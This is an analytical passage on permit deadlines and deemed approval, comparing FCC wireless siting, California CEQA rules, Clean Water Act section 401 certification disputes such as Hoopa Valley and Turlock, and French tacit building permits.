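In September 2025 the FCC opened a rulemaking and asked whether it should reconsider deemed approval for the remaining clocks. It also asked whether authorities were making repeated requests with new demands in each round, and how often they sent incompleteness notices near the deadline. Because these were questions for the public, and the FCC's example of a late objection was the Cambridge case, the document does not establish that these practices are common.

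CTIA told the FCC that companies still had trouble getting every permit they needed within the shot clocks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for deemed approval under all the shot clocks. It also asked for a 15-day clock with automatic approval for certain upgrades that the applicant certifies as supporting public safety or keeping networks running in emergencies. That would leave almost no time for an incompleteness notice to matter. Cities and counties led the early opposition, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC's 'Build America' proposal draws widespread opposition as comments top 3,000*.

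The two sides have made more detailed arguments in a parallel proceeding about cables, for which the FCC has proposed a 120-day clock. *ISPs, Cities Still Miles Apart on Permitting* (Neenan, 2026) reports that several broadband companies and trade groups want 60 days for standard requests and 90 for complex ones. NTCA, one of the trade groups, argued that an extra 30 days can force a company to reschedule crews or miss the construction season. A group of 21 cities and counties called the industry's proposals unsound and potentially dangerous. Their lawyer, Tillman Lay, said the industry had collected few complaints compared with the number of local governments in the country.

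Lay's comparison is a useful check on the industry's anecdotes, but it does not measure delay. Companies have little reason to tell the FCC about permits that arrived on time, and some that gave up on a slow city may not have complained either. A better measure would be the share of applications each authority decided within the time limit, along with the number it found incomplete and the day it issued each incompleteness notice.

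In August 2026 the FCC's regulatory agenda projected that final wireless rules would take effect on 2 November, though its dates may change (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Agenda Targets November to Finalize Wireless Siting Rules*, 2026). Congress is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Representative Buddy Carter conceded in December that his broadband permitting bill, which local governments strongly oppose, would not pass in that Congress (Neenan, *Carter Continues to Back His Permitting Bill*, 2026).

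### Applications that California treats as not received

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Some of the state's permit laws give the agency less time than such a study takes, and deem the project approved if the agency does not act in time. An agency subject to both requirements would have to break one of the laws or deny the project.

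Section 15111 of the guidelines for applying CEQA, the California Code of Regulations' *Projects with Short Time Periods for Approval* (2024), resolves the conflict by moving the start of the clock. The agency must treat the application as "not received for filing" until the environmental work has advanced far enough for the agency to finish it within the permit deadline. The section applies if three conditions hold:

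- the permit law sets a deadline of six months or less
- the project becomes approved by law if the agency takes no action in that time
- the project involves a permit, lease, licence or similar entitlement

The regulation's examples include a 10-day limit for oil and gas permits, a 15-day limit for timber harvesting plans and a 90-day limit for permits from the commission that oversees development around San Francisco Bay. Suppose an oil company submits everything the permit law requires on 1 March, and the environmental study takes until the end of July. The agency would treat the application as received when the study is finished, so it would meet its deadline by deciding within ten days of that date, about five months after the company applied.

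An applicant who receives an incompleteness notice can restart the clock by supplying what the notice asks for. But under section 15111, the applicant may have nothing left to supply, because the agency may be waiting for its own study. The agency also judges when that study has gone far enough, so it could delay its own deadline by giving the study low priority.

The oil company no longer gets a decision within ten days, but the agency must still complete the environmental document and decide on the project within the period set by the Permit Streamlining Act, the state's general law on deadlines for development permits. Section 15111 cannot postpone that act's deadlines, because the first of the three conditions excludes them.

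California's Section 15111 is easier to defend than a strict completeness check that a city adopts to avoid a new deadline, because it is a published rule, applies to every applicant for the permits concerned, and protects a study that another law requires. Minnesota handles the same conflict more openly, by extending the deadline to 60 days after the required process ends. An applicant there can see that the application is pending and which event will start the final 60 days, while in California the official date of receipt depends on the agency's view of its own progress.

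### The CERTAIN Act

The *CERTAIN Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Scott Peters, would limit how long a federal agency can keep calling an application incomplete. The text dated 30 March would require the agency to acknowledge an application immediately and decide within 30 days whether it is complete. If it is not, the agency would have to ask for what is missing in clear and specific terms. Later requests could not add new items unless the agency showed that it needed them to fulfil a legal duty.

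The agency would then have 60 days from its request to accept the application as complete or deny it. If it did neither, the application would be deemed complete unless the agency attested in writing to what was wrong, either giving evidence that the applicant had not responded or explaining why the response was materially deficient. The attestation would give the agency 30 more days, and a second would give it another 30.

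After that, the agency could keep the application from being deemed complete only by denying it or by finding that the applicant was not acting in good faith. A finding of bad faith would count as a denial, which the applicant could challenge in court, with a ruling due within 90 days. An agency that used all its time at each step would reach this point 150 days after acknowledging the application. The agency must repeat its request until the application is complete, but the text does not specify whether a repeated request starts a new 60 days, which could lengthen the process.

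Under the bill, an application can be deemed complete automatically, but the decision on the project is left to officials and courts. Once an application is deemed complete, the agency has 30 days to tell the applicant what environmental review the project needs. If the agency misses that or any later deadline, the applicant can sue, and the court must presume that the delay was unreasonable unless the agency shows otherwise.

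Requiring an official to sign a statement of what is missing makes it harder to stall an application with vague objections. It adds little work for a conscientious agency, since a reviewer who has found a real gap can describe it. The bill works less well when an honest applicant cannot produce a necessary study. Once the second attestation process is over, the agency can no longer wait for the study. It must either accept the application as complete without it or deny the application with written reasons that the record supports.

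## Water quality certification: withdrawn applications and refusals on day 363

Under section 401 of the US Clean Water Act, state agencies already have to choose between deciding an application without a study and denying it. Anyone who needs a federal licence or permit for a project that may discharge into federally protected waters must ask the state where the discharge begins to certify that the discharge will meet water quality requirements. The state has a "reasonable period of time" to act, of at most one year from the day it receives the request. If it "fails or refuses to act" in that time, it can no longer block the licence or permit or attach conditions to it.

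The statute has no procedure for declaring a request incomplete or for pausing or resetting the one-year deadline. Some states have gained time by getting applicants to withdraw their requests shortly before the deadline and refile them, as companies do in merger reviews. States have also denied requests without prejudice, which leaves applicants free to apply again.

### What a state loses after a year

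Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Turlock Irrigation District and Modesto Irrigation District v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2022), a state can certify a project, certify it with conditions, deny certification or fail to act. A denial prevents the federal agency from issuing a long-term licence, and any conditions become binding terms of the licence.

A state that fails to act waives its certification power, but the waiver does not count as approval of the project. For a non-federal dam, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) still decides whether to issue a license and on what terms. The state's conditions become recommendations, which FERC may reject.

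Suppose a state wants a dam to release more cold water in summer to protect fish. If the state certifies the dam on time with that condition, the owner must release the water, but if it misses the deadline, FERC decides whether the owner has to. The project still gets a federal review, so the public loses less than when a permit takes effect with no decision at all. But the loss lasts a long time. Dam licences run for 30 to 50 years, according to Breakthrough Journal's *The Unmistakable Need for BAAJA’s Clean Water Act 401 Reform*, an article in favour of limiting the states' power.

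The owner of an existing dam may also be in no hurry. When a licence expires before FERC has decided on a new one, FERC must issue annual licences that let the dam keep operating on the old terms. The owner can therefore go on selling electricity and may avoid stricter conditions for years, whereas a pipeline developer loses money while it waits for certification.

### The yearly withdrawals in Hoopa Valley

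PacifiCorp, an electricity company, operated dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California under a 1954 licence. To get a new licence, it needed water quality certification from both states. Under a written agreement with the state agencies, the company withdrew its request each year before the deadline and filed it again, and the agencies took no action on it. This continued for more than ten years, although the request was complete and ready for review throughout.

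The delay suited PacifiCorp. Judge Randolph, who wrote the *Turlock* opinion, noted evidence that the company did not want a new licence immediately, because current environmental standards would have required it to decommission some of the dams. It may have been hoping to get federal money first. Meanwhile it held annual licences on the 1954 terms, which presumably included far fewer environmental conditions.

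The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, was not a party to the agreement. It asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their power. FERC refused in 2014, reasoning that the statute addresses whether a state acts, not how often an applicant withdraws and refiles.

In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit overturned that decision and held that the states had failed and refused to act. *Commissioner James Danly Statement* (2021), a dissent from a later FERC order, quotes the court's concern that the scheme "could be used to indefinitely delay federal licensing proceedings". The court also objected that the states had taken over FERC's control of whether and when to issue a licence. In December 2019, the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

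A consent requirement like New York's would not have protected against delay on the Klamath, because the company and the states both wanted the delay, which harmed people outside the agreement. That is a good reason for a deadline that the two sides cannot extend by themselves.

The remedy fitted the problem less well. The tribe ended the states' delay, but the states lost their power to impose conditions on the dams as a result. An order to decide within, say, 60 days would have ended the delay and kept the states' review, but section 401 provides only for waiver.

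FERC soon applied the ruling to a case with no written agreement like PacifiCorp's. Emails showed that California officials had prompted Placer County's water agency to withdraw and resubmit its request shortly before the deadline, and FERC treated this as a failure to act. It also found that New York had waived its power over the Constitution Pipeline, a planned gas line.

### Incomplete requests and unprompted withdrawals

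In 2018 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the year starts when the state receives a request, even if the request is incomplete. Otherwise, a state could postpone its deadline by repeatedly asking for more information. New York's environmental department had argued in the case, which concerned a pipeline, that an incomplete request does not start the year. That rule would have reduced states' need for withdrawals. The court suggested that a state could instead deny an incomplete request without prejudice, which would count as acting on it.

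Unlike a city under the zoning and antenna rules, a state reviewing a dam gains no time by telling the applicant in the first month that a document is missing. The notice may still lead the applicant to supply it. If the document never arrives, the state will have to certify without it, deny the request or waive its power to certify.

In 2021 the Second Circuit also rejected a much shorter delay than the one on the Klamath. New York's department and a pipeline company had agreed to move the official date of receipt by about five weeks, and the department denied the request within a year of the new date. The court counted from the actual date of receipt and found the denial too late. Danly quotes the court's view that Congress wanted to "reduce flexibility in favor of protecting the overall federal licensing regime".

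Other courts have been more reluctant to find a waiver when an applicant withdraws a request. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit overturned a FERC finding that North Carolina had waived its power over a small dam, because the evidence did not show that the state and the owner had coordinated the withdrawals. The court read *Hoopa Valley* as a case about a written agreement that required state agencies to take no action year after year. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit overturned similar findings against California, whose officials had merely accepted applicants' decisions to withdraw.

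Whether a state keeps its power can therefore depend on what its officials put in writing. A state that emails an applicant to ask for a withdrawal may lose its say over a dam for decades, but it probably will not if the applicant withdraws by its own choice. This distinction is fair to a state that did nothing to cause the delay. It also gives officials a reason to avoid written requests, and an applicant who expects a denial may withdraw without being asked.

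### The denials in Turlock

In *Turlock*, the state gained time without the applicants' help. The Turlock and Modesto Irrigation Districts own two hydroelectric projects on the Tuolumne River. The licence for the larger one, Don Pedro, expired in 2016. The smaller one, La Grange, had operated since the 1890s, but FERC decided in 2012 that it needed a licence. The districts applied to FERC for licences for both projects in 2017 and then asked California's State Water Resources Control Board for certification three times.

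| Request | Board's decision | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January 2018 | 24 January 2019 | 363 days | Denial without prejudice |
| 22 April 2019 | 20 April 2020 | 364 days | Denial without prejudice |
| July 2020 | January 2021 | About six months | Certification with some 45 conditions |

The board gave two reasons for its first denial. FERC had not finished its analysis under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study environmental effects. The districts had not begun the study required by the California Environmental Quality Act, and the board could not certify the projects under state law until that study was complete. The board said it was not judging the technical merits.

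The second request was "substantively unchanged", and the board denied it with the same explanation. In June 2020 California changed its law to let the board certify a project before the state study was finished if waiting created a substantial risk of waiver. The districts filed a third request in July. In October, while it was pending, they asked FERC to declare that the board had already waived its power. They withdrew the request in November, but the board certified the projects anyway.

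The districts objected to the conditions, which would become recommendations if the board had waived its power. FERC decided that the board had not waived it, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in June 2022. Judge Randolph reasoned that the board had acted each time it denied a request. A denial has a legal effect because it prevents FERC from issuing a licence, whereas the agencies in *Hoopa Valley* had agreed to do nothing. PacifiCorp's request in that case had also been ready for review for more than a decade, while the districts' requests lacked studies the board needed.

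The words "without prejudice" did not affect the result. They meant that the districts could apply again and that the denial did not settle any issue for later requests. The districts' lawyer told the court that their case did not depend on those words.

### Whether a state could deny requests forever

The districts argued that if such denials count as action, a state could issue one after another and the one-year limit would have no effect. Randolph called this a slippery slope argument, whose force depends on how plausible its predictions are. FERC had already acknowledged that courts might treat repeated denials like the withdrawals in *Hoopa Valley*, especially denials that rest on no substantive conclusion, but it did not specify how many denials would be too many.

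James Danly, one of FERC's commissioners, thought the districts' case had already reached that point. He had first voted with his colleagues but changed his mind when the districts asked FERC to reconsider. In his dissent, he pointed out that the board had acknowledged the first request, found that it met the state's filing requirements and identified the one-year deadline. The board asked for no further information, then denied the request two days before the deadline and told the districts to file again if they wanted to keep an application active.

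The second denial added, without elaboration, that the projects did not comply with water quality standards. The board then certified an identical third request after the districts had asked FERC to find a waiver. Danly considered denying without prejudice the same device as asking for a withdrawal, except that a denial does not need the applicant's cooperation. He added that FERC was defending the denials with essentially the argument it had lost in *Hoopa Valley*.

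The practice predates that ruling. Danly cites a 2010 handbook in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described both withdrawals and denials without prejudice as ways states got more time, though it endorsed neither. He also lists eight "other" proceedings in which California's board had denied certification without prejudice. Two of the eight are the Don Pedro and La Grange projects themselves, but the remaining six show that what the districts worried about had happened before.

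Danly's evidence is strongest on how the board used its year. The requests were complete under the state's filing rules, though the court described them as incomplete. They lacked a study the board needed before it could decide. If the board knew in February 2018 that it could not certify the projects without that study, waiting until the following January to deny the requests gave the board more time but did little for the districts.

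On the other hand, the districts were responsible for the state study, because they are public agencies and California law made them the lead agencies for their own projects. They had not begun the study by the first denial, or by the second 15 months later. The board was therefore waiting for something that only the applicants could provide. A denial that rested only on the unfinished federal analysis would be harder to defend, because FERC was responsible for that analysis and the districts could not complete it.

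The change in California's law supports both sides. It explains how the board could certify the third request without the study, and it suggests that the risk of waiver still put pressure on the state. But the rule that had constrained the board was California's own, and the state removed it once the risk became serious. If a state's own procedural rules could always justify a denial, the state could lengthen its review by requiring another study. In a 2020 case, FERC had rejected the board's argument that it could not certify a project until the state study, which often takes more than a year, was complete.

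Unlike a withdrawal, a denial gives the applicant something to appeal. Danly answered that a possible appeal in state court did not remedy the use of denials to override the deadline. An appeal would also have been of limited use to the districts, because even if the state court agreed with them that the board should have acted on the merits, the districts would probably have had to wait for the board to decide again.

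### Applications without the necessary information

The districts argued that a denial prevents waiver only if it is on the merits. FERC's lawyers replied that this rule would create the opposite problem, because an applicant could file a request without enough documents and wait out the year. The state would then have to certify the project without the information it needed or lose its power to decide. Randolph accepted that this risk made FERC's interpretation reasonable.

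Suppose a dam owner files a two-page request with no fish study and ignores the state's letters. Even an incomplete request starts the state's one-year review period, so the state cannot delay the start. If the state may not deny the request for lack of information, the owner can avoid the state's conditions by refusing to cooperate. An owner operating on old licence terms could do this with little loss, since the dam keeps running during the year.

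A ban on denials for missing information would not always force a state to approve a project without the information it needs, so the choice is not quite as stark as FERC's lawyers suggested. The state could still deny the request because the owner has not shown that the discharge will meet the standards. That would be a decision on the merits, as it is when a court rules against someone who fails to prove their case.

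A merits requirement would do little to stop protective denials if a state could meet it just by stating that the applicant had not proved compliance. The board could have added such a sentence about the districts, and its second denial contained something close to that. Texas responded to a similar problem with generic plat refusals by requiring specific reasons.

The number of denials is a poor guide to which side is stalling. A court could more usefully consider what the state did during the year, including whether it promptly told the applicant what it needed and whether the applicant was able to supply it. The board's first denial looks weak by this standard, because the board had asked for no further information. The second is easier to defend, because by then the districts had a letter naming the missing study, and they submitted substantively the same request without starting the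 study.

Section 401 does not contain such a test, and the D.C. Circuit did not adopt one. But Randolph noted that the danger of endless denials might depend on the state's reasons and on whether it was following its own law. A court might therefore rule differently if a state denied a complete request.

### The certification rules of 2020, 2023 and 2026

EPA writes the regulations under which states carry out section 401, and it has replaced them three times since 2020. None of these rules can extend the one-year limit, because Congress set it in the statute.

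| Rule | What starts the clock | Ways of gaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Receipt of the request | States may not stop or pause the clock |
| 2023 | Receipt of a request, which may have to include extra items the state requires | Some automatic extensions within the one-year limit; no ban on withdraw-and-resubmit |
| 2026 | Receipt of a request with the items on a single federal checklist | States may not ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit |

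Before 2020, states could take longer than the one-year limit by stopping or pausing the certification process, according to *New EPA Clean Water Act Rule Attempts to Streamline Permitting Process*, a summary of the 2020 rule by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel. The rule prohibited this practice and, more controversially, narrowed the conditions that states could impose.

The 2023 rule gave states more control over timing. A state could automatically extend a review period shorter than one year if it needed to give public notice or if an event beyond its control interfered, according to the law firm Nossaman's *EPA Proposes Limitations To States' Clean Water Act Section 401 Permitting Power* (2026). The extended period could not exceed one year. States could also ask applicants to include more in a request than the federal regulations listed, which gave them some influence over when the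 clock started.

EPA (2026) announced the latest rule on 2 December. The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, accused some states of having "weaponized" certification to block or delay projects for reasons unrelated to water quality. Under the rule, states may no longer ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests, and every request must contain the same information before review can begin. A state that has certified a project can change the certification only if the applicant agrees.

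Requiring the applicant's consent to later changes could make states more cautious. A state that is unsure how a dam will affect fish might otherwise certify it on time and tighten the conditions when better data arrived. If the owner can veto those changes, the state has more reason to demand strict conditions at the start or deny the request.

### Denials without prejudice under the new rule

EPA's summary of the 2026 rule describes a ban on states asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests. It does not mention denials without prejudice, which involve no such ask, and the statute expressly provides for denials. EPA's January proposal allowed states to deny a certification request for lack of information if they described what was missing, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's *EPA Proposes Major Changes to 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026). If the final rule keeps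 that provision, a state could still issue a denial like the board's on day 363.

Applicants would have two arguments against such a denial. The first is that the board told the districts in its 2019 letter to file again if they wanted to keep an application active, which comes close to asking for a resubmission. The second, which may be better, concerns the checklist. The January proposal would have stopped states from requiring more information in an application than the federal regulations do, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2026). An applicant could argue that a state may not deny a request for lacking a study it had no right to demand.

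A state could answer that the checklist specifies the information it needs to begin a review, and that it may need more to decide. EPA's summary fits that answer, describing the checklist as the information required to begin. The rule will therefore probably make denials more common, because states that run short of time can no longer ask applicants to withdraw. Denials would at least put the states' reasons on record and give applicants a decision to appeal.

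It is unclear whether anyone has sued over the 2026 rule, but a lawsuit would not be surprising. The California State Water Resources Control Board (2026) opposed the proposal in February, and a group of state attorneys general also submitted comments on it. Both earlier rules were challenged in court. A federal district court threw out the 2020 rule without first deciding that it was unlawful, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that the district court had no authority to do so. Louisiana and others sued over the 2023 rule, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The new rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026).

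### The 2026 permitting act

A new statute may matter more for these denials than EPA's rule. On 3 December, the day after EPA's announcement, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy and other infrastructure (CBS News, *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*). The act amends section 401, so EPA may have to revise the rule it had just finished.

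The act requires states to meet higher standards of evidence when a court reviews their certification decisions. In November, seventeen state attorneys general raised concerns about the changes to section 401 and other parts of the bill. C2ES Action (2026), an advocacy group that supported the bill, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to assess their objections. The firm concluded that the higher standards would likely be meaningful but "by no means insurmountable". The group had a stake in that conclusion, though the firm conceded part of the states' point.

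A higher standard of evidence could be a problem for a denial like the board's first one, which the board said was not a judgment on the technical merits. A missing study is not evidence that a dam will harm a river, so the state would have to argue that the applicant must prove compliance and had not done so. According to UA.News' *EPA limits states’ authority to block pipelines*, which relays a report in The Hill, the act also bars a state from denying certification if changes to the project would make it meet water quality requirements. A state without the study could reply that it could not know whether any changes would be enough.

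Breakthrough Journal, which described the bill before it passed, reported that applicants and others could still challenge a state's decision in court but not a waiver. That would give an understaffed agency a reason to let the year run out and avoid having to defend a denial under the stricter standard. If it did, people who fish or swim in the river would have no state decision to appeal.

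## French building permits: requests for missing documents

A French town hall reviewing a building permit can postpone its deadline if it asks within a month for any missing documents, whereas a US state reviewing a dam cannot postpone its one-year deadline by calling the application incomplete. Some town halls used the French rule to ask for documents that the law did not require. In 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that such requests do not postpone the deadline.

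### The tacit permit

In France, a builder who receives no decision by the end of the review period holds a tacit permit, the French form of deemed approval. Under the planning code, the town hall has two months to decide on a single house and three months for other buildings, according to *La délivrance des permis de construire* (2024), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court. Small works need only a prior declaration, which the town hall has one month to oppose. The town hall can extend these periods, for example to consult another body, but it must tell the applicant within the first month, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. A decree lists the cases in which silence does not result in a permit.

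The clock starts when the town hall receives a complete file. The Conseil d'État's *Commune de Gorbio* (2023) sets out the rules for incomplete files. The town hall has one month from filing to send the applicant an exhaustive list of the missing documents, and if it sends none, the file counts as complete. The applicant then has three months to supply everything on the list. A full review period begins on the day the town hall receives the missing documents, so the request resets the clock, like the notice in Minnesota's zoning law.

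An applicant who does not supply all the missing documents within three months gets a tacit refusal. The authority's silence therefore counts as approval only if the file is complete, so whether the applicant has a permit can depend on a dispute over one document.

A permit for a house can take up to six months: one for the authority to request missing documents, three for the applicant to supply them and two for the authority to decide. In *permis de construire*, a written question to the government from the Assemblée nationale, the deputy Jean-Marc Nesme complained that a single missing document, often a trivial one, stretched the review to six months even if the applicant supplied it quickly. But under the periods in the code, an applicant who answers within a week has a decision or a tacit permit a little over three months after filing.

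### Requests for documents not on the list

A reform that took effect in October 2007 aimed to guarantee these periods and to set an exhaustive list of documents for each type of application, according to another government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Town halls still asked for documents that were not on the list. Under the code in force in 2016, a request had no effect only if the town hall sent it after the first month, so an early request for an unlisted document could still reset the clock.

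Suppose a woman applied on 1 March 2016 to build a house, with a file containing everything the code required. On 25 March the town hall asked her for a signed copy of its own design charter. Without that request, she would have had a tacit permit on 1 May. If she sent the charter on 20 June, the two-month review period began that day and ended on 20 August. If she declined to sign, she had a tacit refusal on 25 June. She could challenge the refusal in court, but the town hall had already prevented the tacit permit.

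In its review of its 2022 decisions, the Conseil d'État acknowledged that some planning offices requested extra documents to delay tacit approval. It presented its *Saint-Herblain* ruling as an attempt to discourage them. A government decree of May 2019 had already provided that requests for unlisted documents do not change the review period. The ruling then settled what happens when a town hall makes such a request anyway.

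### Saint-Herblain

In *Commune de Saint-Herblain* (Conseil d'État, 2022), the mast company Télédiffusion de France (TDF) had filed a prior declaration for a mobile phone antenna and a fence on 27 July 2020. On 11 August the mayor of Saint-Herblain, in western France, asked TDF to add a simulation of people's exposure to the antenna's radio waves. TDF supplied it on 5 November. On 1 December the mayor opposed the project, saying it would harm its immediate surroundings.

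The planning code does not require such a simulation. The mayor had acted in time only if his request had reset the one-month clock anyway.

| | If the request reset the clock | If the request had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | 5 November | 27 July |
| Clock ends | 5 December | 27 August |
| Effect of the mayor's decision of 1 December | Opposition, four days before the deadline | Withdrawal of an approval over three months old |

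An interim judge in Nantes took the second view in June 2021. If TDF already had its approval, the mayor had withdrawn it without first giving the company a chance to respond. A 2018 law also barred town halls from withdrawing approvals for mobile antennas until the end of 2022. The judge suspended the mayor's decision and gave the town 15 days to issue a certificate stating that it had not opposed the project.

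The Conseil d'État upheld that order on 9 December 2022. It held that a request for a document the code does not require is unlawful and does not interrupt or change the review period, so the applicant has a tacit approval when the original period ends. The same rule covers building permits. In the example of the house, the applicant would now have a tacit permit on 1 May, whatever they did about the charter.

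TDF had complied with the request and still kept its approval. An applicant can therefore keep the earlier date even after sending a document that the town hall had no right to demand. The ruling did not settle whether the antenna harmed its surroundings, which was the mayor's only objection. The certificate was also provisional, since an interim order lasts only until a court decides the case in full.

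### Requests that still reset the clock

*Saint-Herblain* protects applicants from requests for documents outside the code's list, but a town hall can also ask for a listed document that the project does not need. In a February 2025 case from Contes, the authority had asked for a letter from the prefect, the state's local representative, about clearing woodland on the site. The Ministère de l'Écologie's *Les actes relatifs à l’instruction des autorisations d’urbanisme*, a guide for planning offices, explains that the Conseil d'État found it enough that the code mentioned the letter, without examining whether the project required it. The request had therefore reset the clock, and no tacit permit arose.

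This test lets both sides check a request against a published list without arguing about the project. But the list covers many kinds of site and building, so a town hall that wants to delay still has many lawful ways to do so. A town hall that asks for its charter along with one listed document that is missing would presumably still reset the clock.

Applicants have more protection against repeated requests. The Conseil d'État ruled in April 2024 that if the first reply leaves gaps, the town hall can ask again, even after the first month, but the second request does not affect the deadlines. This prevents the endless rounds of requests that New York's environmental department can impose. But the rule is hard on an applicant who sends four of five documents, because the original three months keep running and end in a tacit refusal if the fifth is still missing.

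A town hall asked for a document it already had because the document was inconsistent with the rest of the file. The Tribunal administratif de Versailles (2023) held that this request did not interrupt the clock. A planning office that receives contradictory drawings must therefore resolve the contradiction within the original period or refuse the permit. This is a first-instance ruling, and its distinction between inconsistent and incomplete documents may be hard to apply, since a drawing that lacks a crucial measurement could count as either.

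A refusal must also reach the applicant in time. According to Les EPL's *Droit de l’urbanisme bilan jurisprudentiel de l’année 2024* (2025), the relevant date is the day the postal service first presents the letter, regardless of when it was mailed or how long delivery took. A French mayor who mails a refusal on the last day will therefore probably have granted a tacit permit, whereas a New York official can meet the deadline by mailing a denial that day.

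### Plans changed during review

An applicant can also disrupt the clock by changing the plans while the town hall is reviewing them. In *Gorbio*, the property company Samsud had applied to build two apartment blocks. On 27 October and 25 November 2016, it sent new documents that changed the position of an engineering structure and the landscaping of the car park. If these changes did not affect the clock, Samsud obtained a tacit permit on 29 November, before the mayor refused the project on 26 December.

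Two lower courts ruled for Samsud. The Marseille appeal court reasoned that the new documents could not affect the date of the tacit permit. If that were always so, a developer could wait until the last week to submit a redesign, leaving the town hall no time to study it.

The Conseil d'État overturned the Marseille decision on 1 December 2023. It held that applicants may change a project during the review as long as they do not alter its nature, and that the original deadline normally still applies. But if the town hall cannot examine the changes in the time left, because of their subject, their size or how late they arrive, it can treat the altered project as a new application. It must tell the applicant before the original period ends and give the new date on which silence will mean approval. The new period runs from the day the town hall received the changes, and the town hall has another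 month to ask for documents the changed project requires.

If Gorbio's town hall had sent such a notice on 28 November and the usual three months had applied, the new deadline would have been 25 February 2017, and the refusal of 26 December would have been in time. If it sent nothing, the original deadline should stand. The appeal court had not considered whether the town hall could have dealt with the changes by 29 November, so the case went back to Marseille.

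This arrangement gives an applicant more certainty than a disputed request for documents, because the town hall has to announce the reset and its consequences before the original deadline passes. The applicant may still think the changes were minor and the town hall wanted more time.

The ruling also does not distinguish between the applicant's own changes and those the town hall suggested. The Cour des comptes surveyed about 60 people who had recently obtained planning permission, and one of the main findings was that reviewing staff had asked them for many changes. A town hall could therefore create grounds for a new period by proposing a redesign in the final weeks, much as state officials did by asking dam owners to withdraw their requests. It would have to show that the changes needed more time, so the tactic would work only with substantial changes.

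### Finding out in court

French law treats a request for missing documents as a preparatory step, according to the Ministère de l'Écologie, so an applicant who doubts the request's validity can contest it only in a case against the final decision. Until then, both sides have to act on their own view of whether the clock is running.

An applicant who ignores the request gets a tacit permit at the end of the original period if the document was not on the list, but a tacit refusal after three months if it was. Complying is safer, since TDF lost nothing by doing so, but the applicant may pay for a study that the law does not require. According to the Cour des comptes, an additional environmental study costs several thousand euros.

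A town hall may keep reviewing a project without knowing that it has already approved it. It can withdraw a permit only if the permit is unlawful, and must do so within three months and after hearing the applicant. Suppose the woman with the house files on 1 March 2027 and the other dates stay the same. Her tacit permit arises on 1 May, and the town hall can withdraw it until 1 August. But the town hall counts from the arrival of the charter on 20 June, thinks it has until 20 August, and refuses the permit on 10 August. By then it can neither refuse nor withdraw the permit, even if the house breaks the local plan.

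A developer whose lawyer recognises that a request is void has a reason to say nothing, send the document near the end of the three months allowed for replying, and let the time for withdrawing the tacit permit run out. The risk is small, because if the request is valid, the developer has still answered in time and has lost only time. The prefect can still refer an unlawful tacit permit to a court within two months of receiving it, as a document from the Assemblée nationale notes.

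It is hard to sympathize with a town hall that demands its own charter, since it could have checked the code first. In cases like the inconsistent drawings in Versailles, though, an official could reasonably believe that the clock had stopped. When a request is open to doubt, a planning office can avoid the problem by counting from the original filing date and deciding before the resulting deadline. That would also remove most of the benefit of making a doubtful request.

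As in Texas, the applicant may have to sue to get the approval recognised. The Cour des comptes recommended that holders of tacit permits be guaranteed a certificate on request, showing that they filed the documents and when the file went to the prefect. TDF waited almost seven months after the mayor's decision for a court to order its certificate, and the appeal lasted until December 2022.

A planning law of 26 November 2025 should shorten the wait. An interim judge can suspend a refusal only after finding both urgency and serious doubt about its legality. The law makes the judge presume urgency when an applicant challenges a refusal, according to a summary by the Ministère de l'Écologie. It also gives the authority only two months from the start of the case to give new reasons for refusing. Neither change lets an applicant contest a document request during the review, so the parties still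 learn whether the request was void only after a refusal.

The law also helps permit holders facing challenges. Opponents now have one month to ask the authority to reconsider a permit, and asking no longer gives them extra time to sue. This matters for a tacit permit because, as the Ministère de l'Écologie observes, a lawsuit often blocks construction in practice even though the holder may legally start work.

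### How often town halls ask

The Cour des comptes found that requests for non-compulsory documents persisted in 2024, but gave no figure. Its clearest example is Grenoble, which obliges every applicant to sign its housing charter by including the charter among the documents requested during the review. The charter goes beyond the planning rules, for instance by excluding PVC window frames. Under *Saint-Herblain*, a request for the signed charter alone would not stop the clock.

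Developers told the auditors that they usually complied with such demands to protect their reputation, and that a court would seldom rule soon enough to save the project. Rejected developers have begun to sue more often, but court rulings are still a poor measure of how common the requests are, because they leave out everyone who complied.

The auditors also found that town halls met their deadlines in the great majority of cases, but the deadline runs only from the day the file is complete. A town hall that spends three months collecting documents and then decides a house application in two months has met it. The survey covered only people who had just received permission, so it excludes anyone who gave up after a request for documents or received a tacit refusal.

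National statistics do not fill the gap. They show about 194,000 building permit applications a year between 2017 and 2022, and the auditors doubted even that count. In Saint-Étienne, the planning staff's application software cannot track deadlines, so it would not alert them to a tacit permit.

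## New chemicals in the United States: suspensions the applicant agrees to

Under the US rules on new chemicals, the company that wants to make a chemical can suspend the review deadline, whereas a French town hall can reset its deadline without the builder's agreement. The government reports that companies have agreed to suspensions in almost every late review since 2016. Until that year, a company could begin production if EPA had not acted within 90 days. Congress then abolished that default. Comparing reviews before and after the change may show how a default affects an agency, although much else changed at the same time.

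### Production after 90 days

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals such as solvents and fuels. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Premanufacture Notification* (1999) defines a chemical as new if it is not on EPA's inventory of chemicals that companies already make or process in the United States. Anyone who wants to make or import a new chemical commercially must first send EPA a premanufacture notice, unless an exemption applies.

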